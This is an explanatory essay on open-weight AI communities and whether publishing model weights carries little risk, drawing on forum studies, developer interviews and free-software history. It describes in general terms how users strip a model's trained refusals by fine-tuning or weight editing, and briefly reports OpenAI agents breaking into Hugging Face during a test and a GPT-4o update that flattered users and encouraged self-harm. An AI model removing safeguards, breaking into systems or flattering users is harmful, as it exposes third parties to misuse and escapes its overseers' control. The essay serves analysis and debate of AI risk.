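# Open-source AI communities and the belief that releasing models carries little risk

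## Open weights, the people who share them, and what a low-risk judgement is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through its developer's app or programming interface, which lets the developer monitor use and withdraw access. Anthropic's Claude is closed, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is open-weight. A large community has formed around open-weight models, including hobbyists who run them at home, companies and research groups that publish them, and the platform where people share most of the files. Many members judge that publishing a model's weights adds little danger, and some think restricting publication would be more dangerous.

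Other people who know the technology well disagree. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues granted that openness had done far more good than harm until then, but argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to publish, at least at first.

### What comes with the weights

A language model's weights are the numbers it multiplies by when it predicts text. The model turns a text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. Training adjusts the weights, over an enormous quantity of text, until the predictions are good. For a leading model this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. The trained weights are stored in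 a set of files, which anyone who has them can copy for almost nothing.

The files are often smaller than a newcomer would guess. A model with 20 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 40 gigabytes. Hobbyists commonly store each weight less precisely, which is called quantisation. At four bits per weight, the same model takes up 10 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. The largest open-weight models are many times bigger and need specialised hardware, which users can rent from a cloud company.

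Most people in these communities loosely call all of this "open source". The free software movement of the 1980s campaigned for everyone's freedom to run, study, modify and share program code, and the Open Source Initiative has maintained a formal definition of open source software since 1998 (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025, *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*). In October 2024 the Initiative published a definition for AI, which requires developers to supply the code, the parameters and information about the training data. Most public models do not meet it. Meta, for instance, puts restrictive conditions on its Llama models and does not release the training code. Someone with only the weights cannot rebuild a model from scratch but can still run and alter it, so the difference matters little for questions of risk.

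Someone who holds a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. A request to a closed model goes to the developer's computers, where a filter may block it, the model may refuse it because of its training, or another filter may catch the answer. The developer can also check its records for patterns of abuse and ban the account. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals come with the file when someone runs the model on a home computer. A developer can publish its filters alongside the model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially switch them off.

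Users can also remove a model's trained refusals. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a fresh set of examples, costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did and can teach a model to answer requests it used to decline. Editing the weights directly can have the same effect. The communities call the result an "uncensored" model, and Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens the refusals too, even when the user doesn't intend it.

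People also trick closed models into giving harmful answers with cleverly worded prompts, and researchers have used the fine-tuning services that some closed developers sell to weaken the safeguards. Hardware limits what most people can do with the largest open models, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of those models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they add that once one person has removed a model's safeguards, everyone else can download that copy.

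The same freedom has benefits. A hospital can use a model while keeping patient records on its own machines. Researchers can study a model's internals, which the interface to a closed model seldom allows. Home users know that no company will change or withdraw the copy on their disk.

That last attraction is also why nobody can recall a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have done little more than publish a better version and ask people to switch. A hosting platform can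 take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined user will find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere.

Even some developers who publish weights accept that a release can't be undone. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, wrote the framework of Tse and colleagues with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework describes open-weight releases as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This doesn't make a release dangerous in itself, since a harmless model stays harmless however widely it is copied. It does mean that a developer who misjudges an open model can't correct the mistake by withdrawing it, as they could with a closed one.

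### Who runs, publishes and hosts the models

The best-known gathering place for people who run models at home is r/LocalLLaMA, a forum on Reddit. It dates from March 2023 and is named after LLaMA, the Meta model that popularized running language models on one's own computer, though members now discuss any model they can run locally. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, gathered the forum's posts up to the end of January 2025 and found about 730,000 comments from 61,408 people. By April 2025 it ranked in the top 1% of Reddit's forums by size. The forum's tone is hobbyist, but casual users, enthusiasts and people who work in the industry all post there.

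The next group is the companies and research groups that develop models and publish the weights. The companies include Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China; Mistral in France; and Nvidia, Meta and Google, with its Gemma models, in the United States. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) traces the practice of publishing large language models to EleutherAI, a grassroots research group that formed on the chat service Discord to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT and released its first model, GPT-Neo, in March 2021. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models with their training data and code, which is more than nearly all the companies release.

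Open-weight models are now capable and widely used. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, as a match for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps by itself. Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and that they generally trail the best American closed models by a narrowing gap. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, put open models' share of real-world AI use at roughly a third in its first report on the state of open-source AI.

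Releasing a model's weights does not show what a company believes about the risk. It may think the risk is small or worth taking, or it may have commercial reasons that have little to do with risk. Z.ai publishes some of the strongest open weights in the world, and it has also put its name to a document about how people can remove such models' safeguards and use them maliciously. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b while keeping its best models closed.

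The two groups meet on Hugging Face. The company runs a website, the Hub, where anyone can post a model, download one, or publish an altered version of another person's model. Nvidia agreed to buy the platform in September 2026, and its chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 18 million people use it to share more than 3 million models. For 2025, Hugging Face (2026) had counted 13 million users and a little over 2 million models. Developers without an institution behind them accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, largely by shrinking, adapting and passing on models that companies had trained. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 113,000 models derived from it.

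The figure of eighteen million users doesn't show how many people believe that releasing models carries little risk. No one has polled them about risk, and many come for a free tool that sorts documents. The model count also needs caution, because about half of the models on the Hub have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. The median model downloaded in 2025 was small, at 406 million parameters, though a minority of very large ones raised the mean to 20.8 billion.

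The claim that publishing a model is nearly always harmless is very probably right, but it does little to settle the dispute, which concerns a small number of the most capable models. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to these models and say they want to avoid creating friction for the rest of the open ecosystem.

### Three claims that people run together

"Open models are safe" can mean at least three things. The first is that AI in general is low-risk, so it hardly matters who holds it. The second, which is the low-risk judgement proper, is that publishing a model's weights adds little to whatever danger AI already poses. The third, the comparative claim, is that restricting release is more dangerous than allowing it, usually because restriction would concentrate power or deprive defenders of tools.

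Someone can consistently accept the low-risk judgement and the comparative claim while rejecting the claim that AI is low-risk. Ines, an invented example, looks after the computers of a water company and runs a coding model at home in the evenings. She thinks AI is dangerous, because she expects systems within ten years that could black out a country and doubts that anyone will have them under control. But she isn't worried when a developer publishes another open-weight model, since three models about as good are already on her disk and everybody else's. She fears far stronger systems that never leave their owners' data centres. She would also vote against a law that made developers get a licence before publishing weights. She thinks it would leave the strongest systems with four or five companies and take away the tool she uses to look for holes in her own network.

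Ines already believes that an AI system can help someone break into a power station, so a demonstration of this would not change her mind about open weights. Evidence that someone had used a published model to do harm they could not have done without it could change her mind. Her neighbour on the forum also holds the low-risk judgement, but his follows almost directly from his belief that language models are glorified autocomplete. A sufficiently alarming demonstration ought to weaken both of his beliefs.

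The comparative claim depends even less on judging the risk to be low, since a person can think that open release adds serious risk and still favour it because the alternative looks worse. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made two arguments to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. He argued that, with capable models already free to download, restrictions on American developers would hardly keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. That is a reason to think that one more American release adds little risk. He also objected to leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies, and that objection would stand even if each release added a good deal of risk.

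Both the low-risk judgement and its denial are about marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with closed models, existing open models, search engines and other tools. This reasoning can favour openness even among people who worry about AI. Tse and colleagues include misuse and accidents in their framework but leave out loss of control, the scenario in which AI systems escape human direction. They exclude it because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than proprietary release does, though they do not call it harmless.

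The subtraction has a weakness because small increments add up, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Suppose, with invented figures, that every major release raises the expected harm from misuse by 2%, measured against a world that already contains the previous release. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but after twenty releases the expected harm is nearly 50% higher than at the start. Someone who says "little risk" may therefore be right if they mean each model, but wrong if they mean the practice of releasing models. The comparative claim requires a broader calculation, because it compares a policy of restriction, including the harms that restriction itself would cause, with a policy of leaving developers free to publish.

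Whether the low-risk judgement is right also depends on when it was made. In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought the models available then arguably fell short of the threshold for the most extreme risks, but they expected later ones to cross it. Someone who judged open models by what a home computer could run that year may have been right, but would need to reassess now.

Two different processes can explain why so many members of a community share a view. Self-selection means that people join or leave a community because of views they already hold; someone who fears open-weight models has little reason to join r/LocalLLaMA. Social influence means that people change or harden their views because of the community they are in. Either can produce widespread agreement, and neither shows whether the shared view is mistaken, since people pick up true beliefs from their friends as well as false ones.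 What sustains the low-risk judgement and the comparative claim among the people who run, publish and host these models, and are those judgements sound?

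## What members of these communities say about risk

The fullest evidence of how widely members of these communities judge open release to be low-risk, and in what words, comes from r/LocalLLaMA. In a study presented in June 2026, Lee and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin examined what members mean by "open", why they run models at home and how they solve technical problems together. Risk was not among the research questions, but members raised it.

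### How the researchers read the forum

After removing bots, one-word replies and deleted messages, Lee and colleagues had 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments. They looked for relevant discussions using topic modelling, in which a program turns each post into a list of numbers that roughly represents its subject, then groups posts with similar numbers. This produced 56 topics, and the researchers kept 23. Within those, they chose the posts with the most comments, leaving out threads that dealt only with closed models, operating-system trouble or particular hardware. The first author then read the chosen threads and labelled what people had written with short codes, revising the list of codes while reading and discussing doubtful cases with the rest of the team.

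They give two sizes for this sample, first 134 posts and 2,270 comments, then 124 posts and 14,813 comments. The 134 matches their breakdown into 55 posts on openness and adoption and 79 on technical development, and the 14,813 fits their average of about 119 comments per post. Perhaps they coded only 2,270 of the 14,813 comments in the threads, but they don't explain the difference in comments or the difference of ten posts. On either count, they closely read about 0.25% of the posts and at most 2% of the comments.

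### Misuse, bad actors and the black market

Lee and colleagues conclude that members had "a low perception of risk" about the misuse of models and wanted to be free to fine-tune them. The members' main argument was that bad actors will always exist, whether or not models are available, so regulation cannot solve the problem it targets. One asked whether not having a language model stops people from scamming others. This is an everyday version of the marginal-risk argument, which has to be tested against evidence.

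The counts behind this conclusion are less clear. Lee and colleagues report using the codes "perceived risk low" and "perceived risk high" 14 times each. They give the combined total as 20 rather than 28, so either some comments carried both codes or the table contains an error. In both cases, the counts do not show a low-risk majority on the forum.

In the one example given of a high-risk comment, a forum member worried about companies that sell "long-term relationships" with an AI, which seemed isolating, and about the data those companies were probably harvesting. That fear is about commercial products, and someone who has it could still think that publishing weights is harmless, or even a remedy. If the other high-risk comments are similar, forum members may have disagreed very little about open release, but one example isn't enough to tell.

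Members also didn't talk about risk much. The 20 risk codes are fewer than 2% of the roughly 1,260 codes in the part of the study on openness and adoption, while 85 codes are about regulation. Members therefore discussed rules proposed to address AI's dangers about four times as often as the dangers themselves. This is weak evidence of what they think about risk, because people usually visit r/LocalLLaMA for practical help, such as finding out which model will fit on a graphics card.

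Members did care about some kinds of danger. Two of the sampled threads concerned security problems with files in GGUF, the format in which hobbyists usually share models, and one of them was about malicious files. These problems put the person who downloads the model at risk, whereas safety researchers mostly write about the risk that someone will use a model to attack or defraud a stranger.

The members' best-developed argument against restriction also concerns the downloader's safety. If Hugging Face and GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, could no longer carry open models, some members expected a black market to replace them, which would be more dangerous because its channels would be less secure. They trusted the established sites, but, as one put it, "It's another to trust things from a random torrent." A torrent passes files directly between users' computers, with no company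 checking them. The prediction is plausible, but it concerns only tampered files. A restriction that exposed downloaders to more malware might still reduce the number of people who obtain a capable model, so members would need a further argument to show that the total harm would rise.

Lee and colleagues found other members who regarded safety regulation as a front for regulatory capture, meant to monopolise data and centralise control. One predicted that "AI safety" rules would leave only big corporations with access to good training data. Critics also objected to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, because they took it to require a "kill switch", and a developer cannot switch off a copy of a model on somebody else's computer.

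Some community members saw the fact that nobody can recall a released model as a reason to publish. To them, open release was a way to get ahead of legislators, since "enforcement becomes pointless" once people everywhere have the weights. Safety researchers cite the same fact as a reason for caution.

The claim about bad actors supports the judgement that releasing models carries little risk, while the fears of regulatory capture and a black market support the comparative claim. Evidence that open models had enabled serious crimes would undermine only the low-risk judgement.

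### Why they run models at home

Members wrote mostly about what a local model does for them. Apart from debates about openness itself, the largest theme was tinkering, with 284 codes. One member had a local model read the day's news feed and reorder it by interest by around breakfast time. Another, a software developer who expected AI to threaten the profession, wanted to understand the technology early and have "a leg up".

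Privacy also came up often, with 129 codes. One member who used language models in therapy needed to run them locally to protect patients. Another objected to sending code and documents to "some American company that's getting rich off my data." Others had lost patience with commercial services because they were unreliable. One early ChatGPT user complained that updates had broken established workflows countless times, and that prompts that used to give mostly good results then gave wrong ones or none.

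Members disagreed about whether running models at home saves money. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, had cost $20 in electricity at home and would have cost $400 from the cheapest commercial provider. Another calculated that an Apple laptop would have to run a small model at full capacity for six years before the savings over paying OpenAI covered the laptop's price. Several people used both local and commercial models, and kept anything sensitive on the local one.

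Members also wanted models that would not refuse their requests. They called the safety filters on commercial models paternalistic, and one compared a model with such limits to "a dull knife that can't cut." They used uncensored models for writing horror stories and for erotic role-play, which some defended as a safer outlet than conventional pornography. A few had reservations, and one warned that relying on role-play with a model could warp a person's view of other people. But Lee and colleagues found that members sought out models whose safeguards they could remove and whose copies nobody could withdraw, the two properties that most trouble safety researchers.

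A community member and a safety researcher may disagree about whether releasing models carries little risk even if they estimate the same odds of a disaster, because they may be picturing different users. A member who asks for help writing a murder scene and gets a lecture has seen a refusal go wrong and will probably see it happen again soon, but has most likely never met anyone whom a refusal stopped from doing harm. Lee and colleagues did not test whether such experiences shape members' views of risk, but the comments they quote are consistent with that explanation.

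### How far the forum study can be trusted

The study stops at the end of January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best closed models of the time. The open models that can do serious work in computer security came later. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in September 2026 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known web browser weaknesses in 12% of attempts. Members who dismissed the risk of misuse in 2024 were talking about much weaker models, and may have changed their minds since.

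Posts also don't fully reflect what members believe. Comments are usually public replies, often written during a dispute. People who read without posting aren't represented, and a member who privately finds the bad-actor argument weak may decide that saying so isn't worth a quarrel.

A minority of commenters write most of the comments. The sample contains comments from 5,647 people, or 9.2% of everyone who had commented on the forum. Half of these people left a single comment in the sample and three-quarters left no more than two, but the average was 2.62, so the busiest quarter must have written over 60% of the total. Choosing the threads with the most comments also favours contentious topics. Lee and colleagues add that they had no systematic information about the forum's members and that Reddit's users are disproportionately young and male. One person coded all the comments, as is normal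 in this kind of research, so nobody checked whether another reader would have labelled them the same way.

The study is good evidence that these arguments circulate on r/LocalLLaMA and that people there find them natural, but it can't show what share of members accept them. Explicit comments about risk are also scarce, and fourteen comments would be a weak basis for a claim about fourteen hundred people, let alone sixty thousand.

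### Surveys and model documentation

No known survey measures how dangerous open-source AI developers think it is to publish model weights. Existing surveys cover other topics, such as how many developers use open models. Mozilla found that 79% of developers now build with them, a figure that *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, published by Tech Policy Press, cites in discussing the safety debate. But a developer may choose an open model simply because it is cheap, so the figure doesn't show what developers believe about risk.

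Researchers have interviewed developers of open deepfake software directly about harm, though these developers are a small and unusual group. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where people from several sectors imagined good futures for open AI and then tried to agree on steps towards them. Participants disagreed about whether openness is an end in itself or a means, whether it should be mandatory or conditional, and whether it is enough by itself or depends on how people govern and use the technology. The workshop did not measure anyone's estimate of risk, but its results suggest that people who favour openness do not share a single doctrine about it.

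Developers' writing about their own models is an older source. Someone who posts a model on Hugging Face normally adds a model card, a page that describes the model, its intended uses and its limitations. In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) collected 2,347 documents of this kind from Hugging Face and GitHub. Of these, 1,869 came from models that were among the 2,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face in December 2023.

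Gao and colleagues searched these cards for words related to ethics and found them in 656. They read a sample of the 656, and more than a third were false matches, such as a card that mentioned a "private dataset". These figures suggest that only a little over a fifth of all the cards discussed ethics. Many of those cards shared identical wording, which developers had evidently copied from one another, so the researchers grouped the duplicates and analysed 265 documents closely.

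The most common subject in the 265 documents was how a model might behave badly, so the developers who wrote about ethics were not claiming that their models were harmless. But Gao and colleagues found that most of the documents only briefly outlined the risks, and that the little advice on reducing them was too vague to act on. These findings describe the situation at the end of 2023 and cover ethics in general, including biased outputs, without focusing on the release of weights. Here too, a missing ethics section is hard to interpret, because a developer who posts a small model for sorting documents may have nothing to put in one. Some developers may also copy someone else's warning without ever having thought about it.

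### From "tools" to extinction

Members who have explained their views at length differ considerably, even when they reach similar conclusions. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a program that removes a model's refusals, which he calls "censorship". He told NPR in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that AI is an information system, much like a search engine. He accepted that criminals use such models, and called this "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He thinks misuse comes with any useful tool and is no special reason to restrict AI models.

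Weidmann worries about who will have the unrestricted versions. He told NPR that if only the powerful have them, this "will lock in power structures forever." He is working to keep Heretic available in case platforms such as Hugging Face remove altered models.

His two views are in some tension. If a model is only a kind of search engine, it is hard to see why exclusive access to it would entrench anyone permanently. If it is powerful enough to do that, some of the people who download it may also be able to do more harm than they could with a search engine. He could reply that a model's power comes from its usefulness for ordinary work such as research, persuasion and office tasks, and that criminals gain comparatively little from it. That position is coherent, but it depends on a factual claim about what criminals gain, which the comparison with a search engine does not establish.

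Andy Arditi is less sure. On whether Hugging Face should host uncensored models, he told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn". In 2024, he and his colleagues discovered that a small part of a language model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses a request, and that removing this part makes the model much more willing to answer. Many of today's uncensored models rely on that finding. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face had over 6,000 models made with this method, up from about 600 in 2024.

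That debate is narrower than the one about release, because someone can favour publishing weights and still doubt that a popular website should offer ready-made copies with refusals removed. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from handing the result to everyone. Arditi's hesitation shows that someone with technical knowledge of uncensored models can still be uneasy about them, but it isn't evidence that he regrets open models in general.

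EleutherAI, the group that helped start the practice of publishing large language models, also publishes research on AI safety. Lee and colleagues credit it with first applying the term "open source" to a large language model, GPT-NeoX-20B, which came with its training code and data as well as its weights. People who are worried about AI can still want more weights published, because access to them lets outside researchers study a model's internals and test it with stronger attacks.

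Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, holds a view like that of Ines, the invented engineer who fears AI but not open weights. In July 2026, he answered an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing that AI might cause the extinction of Homo sapiens, but that open-weight models are "the mildest one" of all its risks.

He argues that "the real risk is leaks, not releases." He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading company, while staff are testing a new model or have misjudged how powerful it is, and he cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. By the time a developer publishes a model's weights, he says, it has tested the model, and the public has had access to similarly capable ones through paid services for a while. A secret model has not had that exposure,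 yet it takes up only a few terabytes, and a single employee with access and bad intentions could leak it.

He considers a leak dangerous because it would put everyone "back in the situation of open models", so he must accept, perhaps without intending to, that the weights of a sufficiently capable model are dangerous once anyone can copy them. On this reasoning, ordinary releases carry little risk because they come late, when the world has had time to get used to models of that strength. How reassuring this is depends on whether people use the delay to strengthen their defences and on how long it lasts. Hedlin, writing the same year, described the gap between open and closed models as narrowing.

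Sanfilippo thinks openness helps defenders in computer security. He argues that without access to the best models, volunteers who maintain open-source software will miss bugs they could have found, unless a company admits them to its special access programme. Attackers, meanwhile, will find a way to use those models or will train open ones further. This argument for wide access assumes that attackers use open weights too, so how strong it is depends on whether defenders gain more than attackers when both have the same model.

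Biology is a harder case for him. He says the two greatest dangers are an AI system escaping its makers' control and a few individuals creating a catastrophic virus. Such individuals would want a published model with the right knowledge. He answers, crediting Amodei, that developers can leave the hazardous branches of science out of the training data and still have a useful model. A user could try to paste the missing knowledge into the prompt, but he thinks the limit on how much text a model can take in at once is a strong protection against that. His answer assumes that developers will filter their data, including those who would prefer the better benchmark scores they could get without filtering.

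Sanfilippo does not share the hostility to safety rules that Lee and colleagues found on r/LocalLLaMA. He wants strong common rules for the laboratories and an international safety organisation that governments recognise, because he doesn't think a single company should decide for itself whether its model is safe. But he adds that slowing AI down also does harm, because patients die waiting for treatments that it might have helped to discover. He also objects to a handful of chief executives making decisions for humanity just because they have the money and the chips. He ranks open models as the mildest danger, but only provisionally. He wrote that they were "currently" unable to pose the kind of biological threat that worries him, so he would have to reconsider the ranking once one of them could.

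## How a shared belief in openness shapes the reading of risk

Sanfilippo bases his ranking of open models on a fact that could change. Other members may find it harder to revise their judgement that the risk is low, because they connect it with a value that holds their community together. Psychologists who study political disagreement have proposed a mechanism that could explain this difficulty.

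Members of open-source AI communities share the belief that anyone should be free to run and change software for any purpose. As more people come to share this belief, it becomes a sign of belonging, so a person who doubts it may seem like an outsider. A claim that publishing weights is dangerous then threatens the group as well as the policy of publishing them, because a member who accepts the claim appears to side with the companies and officials who want to restrict release. Members therefore look harder for flaws in that claim than in the claim that publishing weights is safe.

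Suppose one study finds that an open-weight model helped novices write working malware, and another finds that it didn't. A member of an open-source AI community asks who paid for the alarming study, how many people took part and whether they could have managed with a search engine. These are good questions, but it is biased not to ask them about the reassuring study too. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* explains that psychologists call judging unwelcome evidence harshly disconfirmation bias, and accepting welcome evidence easily confirmation bias.

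### From free software to local models

The value placed on openness comes from the free software movement, which Richard Stallman founded. In *What is Free Software?*, his GNU Project lists the movement's four freedoms. The one it considers most basic, freedom 0, is the freedom to run a program "as you wish, for any purpose".

Stallman defends this freedom in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He argues that a licence banning torture would fail because licences depend on the state for enforcement, and a state that tortures people will ignore them. Developers also disagree about ethics, so an operating system built from hundreds of components would accumulate incompatible bans, and most users would go back to proprietary software. He also objects in principle to developers controlling how people use their programs. Someone can use a pen to write an order to torture a dissident,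 but he thinks the pen's maker should have no power over what people write with it.

Stallman accepts in this argument that people may put software to horrible uses, and he leaves it to the law to punish crimes such as fraud. He does not claim that misuse is rare or mild. Someone can therefore believe in freedom 0 and still think a particular program very dangerous. The claim that publishing a program adds little danger is a separate factual claim, which does not follow from the belief that people should be free to run it. A community that values this freedom has a motive to accept that claim, because a freedom is easier to defend when it does little harm.

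Freedom 0 also leaves developers room for caution. Stallman writes that they may choose which functions to build and need not add any that lend themselves to activities they disapprove of. According to the GNU Project, even a program that arbitrarily rejects some inputs is consistent with freedom 0, since users can make and share a version without the restriction. By that standard, developers don't violate users' freedom by releasing a model that refuses requests, as long as users may retrain it, or by leaving hazardous biology out of the training data, as Sanfilippo recommends.

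The people who adopted the name "open source" in the late 1990s kept the rule but gave a different reason for it. Paris and colleagues recount that the free software movement's political stance had put companies off, and that the new name presented the same practices as useful to business. In *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, the Open Source Initiative forbids licences to exclude any field of activity, mainly to keep commercial users from being shut out. When developers ask whether they can stop "evil people" from using their program, it answers no: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." This answer is also about rights and does not include an estimate of how much harm evil people will do.

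The split between the free software and open source camps shows how a value can become a mark of identity. The two camps would approve almost the same programs, yet in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* the GNU Project insists that free software supporters "do not accept being mislabeled as open source supporters". They object to the label because they want people to know that they stand for freedom.

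When the Open Source Initiative defined open source AI in 2024, it carried over the freedom to use a system for any purpose. Openness has a looser meaning on r/LocalLLaMA, where Lee and colleagues found that purists disagreed about it. Some counted a model as open source only if anyone could rebuild it from published data and code, while others compared weights to the icons that come with a program, which traditional licences never required anyone to make reproducible. Pragmatists thought this argument was mostly irrelevant. They accepted Meta's restrictive licence because they were unlikely to earn anywhere near its commercial limits, and one asked whether people could be "at least a bit more grateful" for free models.

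Most members of r/LocalLLaMA want to run a model on their own machine, alter it and keep it, rather than enforce the doctrine of the 1980s. Arguments about licences don't threaten their ability to do this, but a proposal to stop developers from publishing weights does. If anything makes these communities defensive, such a proposal is a likely candidate.

### Censorship, paternalism, sovereignty

Some of the communities' everyday words imply a judgement about risk. "Censorship", Weidmann's word for a model's refusals, likens the developer to a government suppressing speech. Anyone who accepts the word has judged a refusal to be wrong before asking whether it prevented harm. The word fits a Chinese model that avoids the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square, because the Chinese government restricts that subject, but it fits a refusal to draft a phishing email much less well, since the user is still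 free to write one.

Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, so the forum's complaint about "paternalistic" filters is fair when a model lectures an adult who wants a horror story. But a refusal to help with a scam protects the scammer's target. Someone who calls both cases paternalism overlooks the target, and the marginal-risk question is mostly about harm to such people.

Lee and colleagues use "sovereignty" as a heading for members' wish to control where their data goes and when their model changes, so the word is partly the researchers' own. The wish is modest, but the word usually refers to a state's right to govern itself, and it makes any outside limit look like an intrusion. Safety researchers also use loaded terms. "Safeguard" presupposes a danger, and "proliferation" likens copying a file to spreading nuclear weapons.

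People pick up a hobby's vocabulary as they take part in it, so their word choice is weak evidence of their motives. Somebody may say "uncensored" only because the files are called that. The vocabulary probably influences newcomers more, because they learn what to call a refusal before they have thought about what refusals are for.

### How deepfake developers reasoned about responsibility

*Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) is the closest study of this reasoning among people who build open AI tools. The researchers interviewed eleven members of a project that makes software for deepfakes, videos in which a program replaces one person's face with another's. They chose the project as an extreme case. A 2019 study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, and the project's leaders had publicly condemned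 such uses.

A project leader posted the invitation in the group's chat server, where more than 500 people were often online at once. All eleven participants identified as men, and most came from the United States or Europe. They included developers, moderators and users, and had a median of seven years' experience in programming and two in AI. Most interviews lasted about an hour.

The developers disapproved of misuse but concluded that they could do very little about it. One leader cited the licence, saying that users of free software face no restrictions "and we can't do anything about that." He had helped to choose that licence, though by then changing it would have required the agreement of many anonymous contributors. A moderator thought that closing the code would "kill the project".

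They had considered adding a filter to block pornographic images, or a watermark to identify the videos as fake. Many thought this was pointless because anyone could remove the restriction from the code. One leader feared it would even do harm, because somebody would publish an unrestricted copy and users would move to a community with no ethical rules or moderators.

Participants cited inevitability as often as the licence. The original face-swapping code was already in circulation, other programs did the same job, and one participant said that "this genie's out of the bottle." When discussing the project's probable use in an attempt to influence an election, a leader said that the people responsible would otherwise have used another app. He was applying marginal-risk reasoning to his own work, and he may well have been right. But the other app's developers could say the same about his,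 and if every developer reasons this way, none of them accepts responsibility for the tools they collectively supply. The argument also doesn't account for improvements to the tools. Some participants played down the danger because convincing deepfakes were hard to make, while the project's leaders were working to make them easier to produce and more convincing.

One participant disagreed about filters. He said a built-in restriction would stop many people who want pornography, because they care about the result and not about how the software works, though it would not stop very good programmers. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), a study of a forum devoted to sexual deepfakes, has evidence for both sides. The forum's members relied partly on open-source software and got around developers' built-in protections, as the project's leaders would have predicted.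 But skill with the software remained one of the main obstacles for people trying to make the videos, which suggests that added difficulty stops some of them.

The project's leaders refused technical help to anyone making pornography and banned people who asked for it. After Google removed the project from its search results and GitHub put it behind a login page, a leader adopted a code of conduct, partly because GitHub required one before it would lift the restriction. At least one leader still put improving the software first. He sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using it for pornography, but he tried not to read those details because he needed the reports to fix bugs.

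Widder and colleagues conclude that the developers treated freedom 0, the freedom to run software for any purpose, as an unquestioned default, and that the platforms encourage this. In its guide to choosing a licence, GitHub offers only licences that protect freedom 0, and tells newcomers that "savvy developers won't touch a project" without one. Beginners therefore learn to value freedom 0 as part of becoming competent developers.

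The interviews are consistent with the identity mechanism but don't establish that it influenced the developers, since much of what they said about removable filters and rival programs was true. The interviews cover one project, before large language models became a hobby, and Widder and colleagues warn against generalising to the rest of open source. Several participants also thought deepfakes could do real harm, so they did not judge the risk to be low. They shared a belief that preventing the harm wasn't up to them, which gave them less reason to work out how large the risk was.

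Some open source developers have challenged this reasoning. In a talk about technologists' responsibilities, Coraline Ada Ehmke went through the deepfake developers' justifications and asked whether they were "comforting fictions". Supporters of the Ethical Source movement want licences that give developers a say in how people use their work. The OpenRAIL licences, which some AI developers have adopted, forbid certain harmful uses.

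### Identity-protective cognition and its replications

The psychological mechanism is called identity-protective cognition, and Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) reported its best-known test in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They reason that one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but a person whose opinion differs from their group's can lose the trust of friends and colleagues. It can therefore make sense for each individual to believe what the group believes, even if everyone suffers when the whole public does so.

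Kahan and colleagues tested whether skill with numbers protects people from this. They gave 1,111 American adults a numeracy test and then a table of invented results to interpret. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while in cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and in 84% of the others, so the figures favour gun control. But many people notice that 223 is the largest number and conclude that gun control made crime worse.

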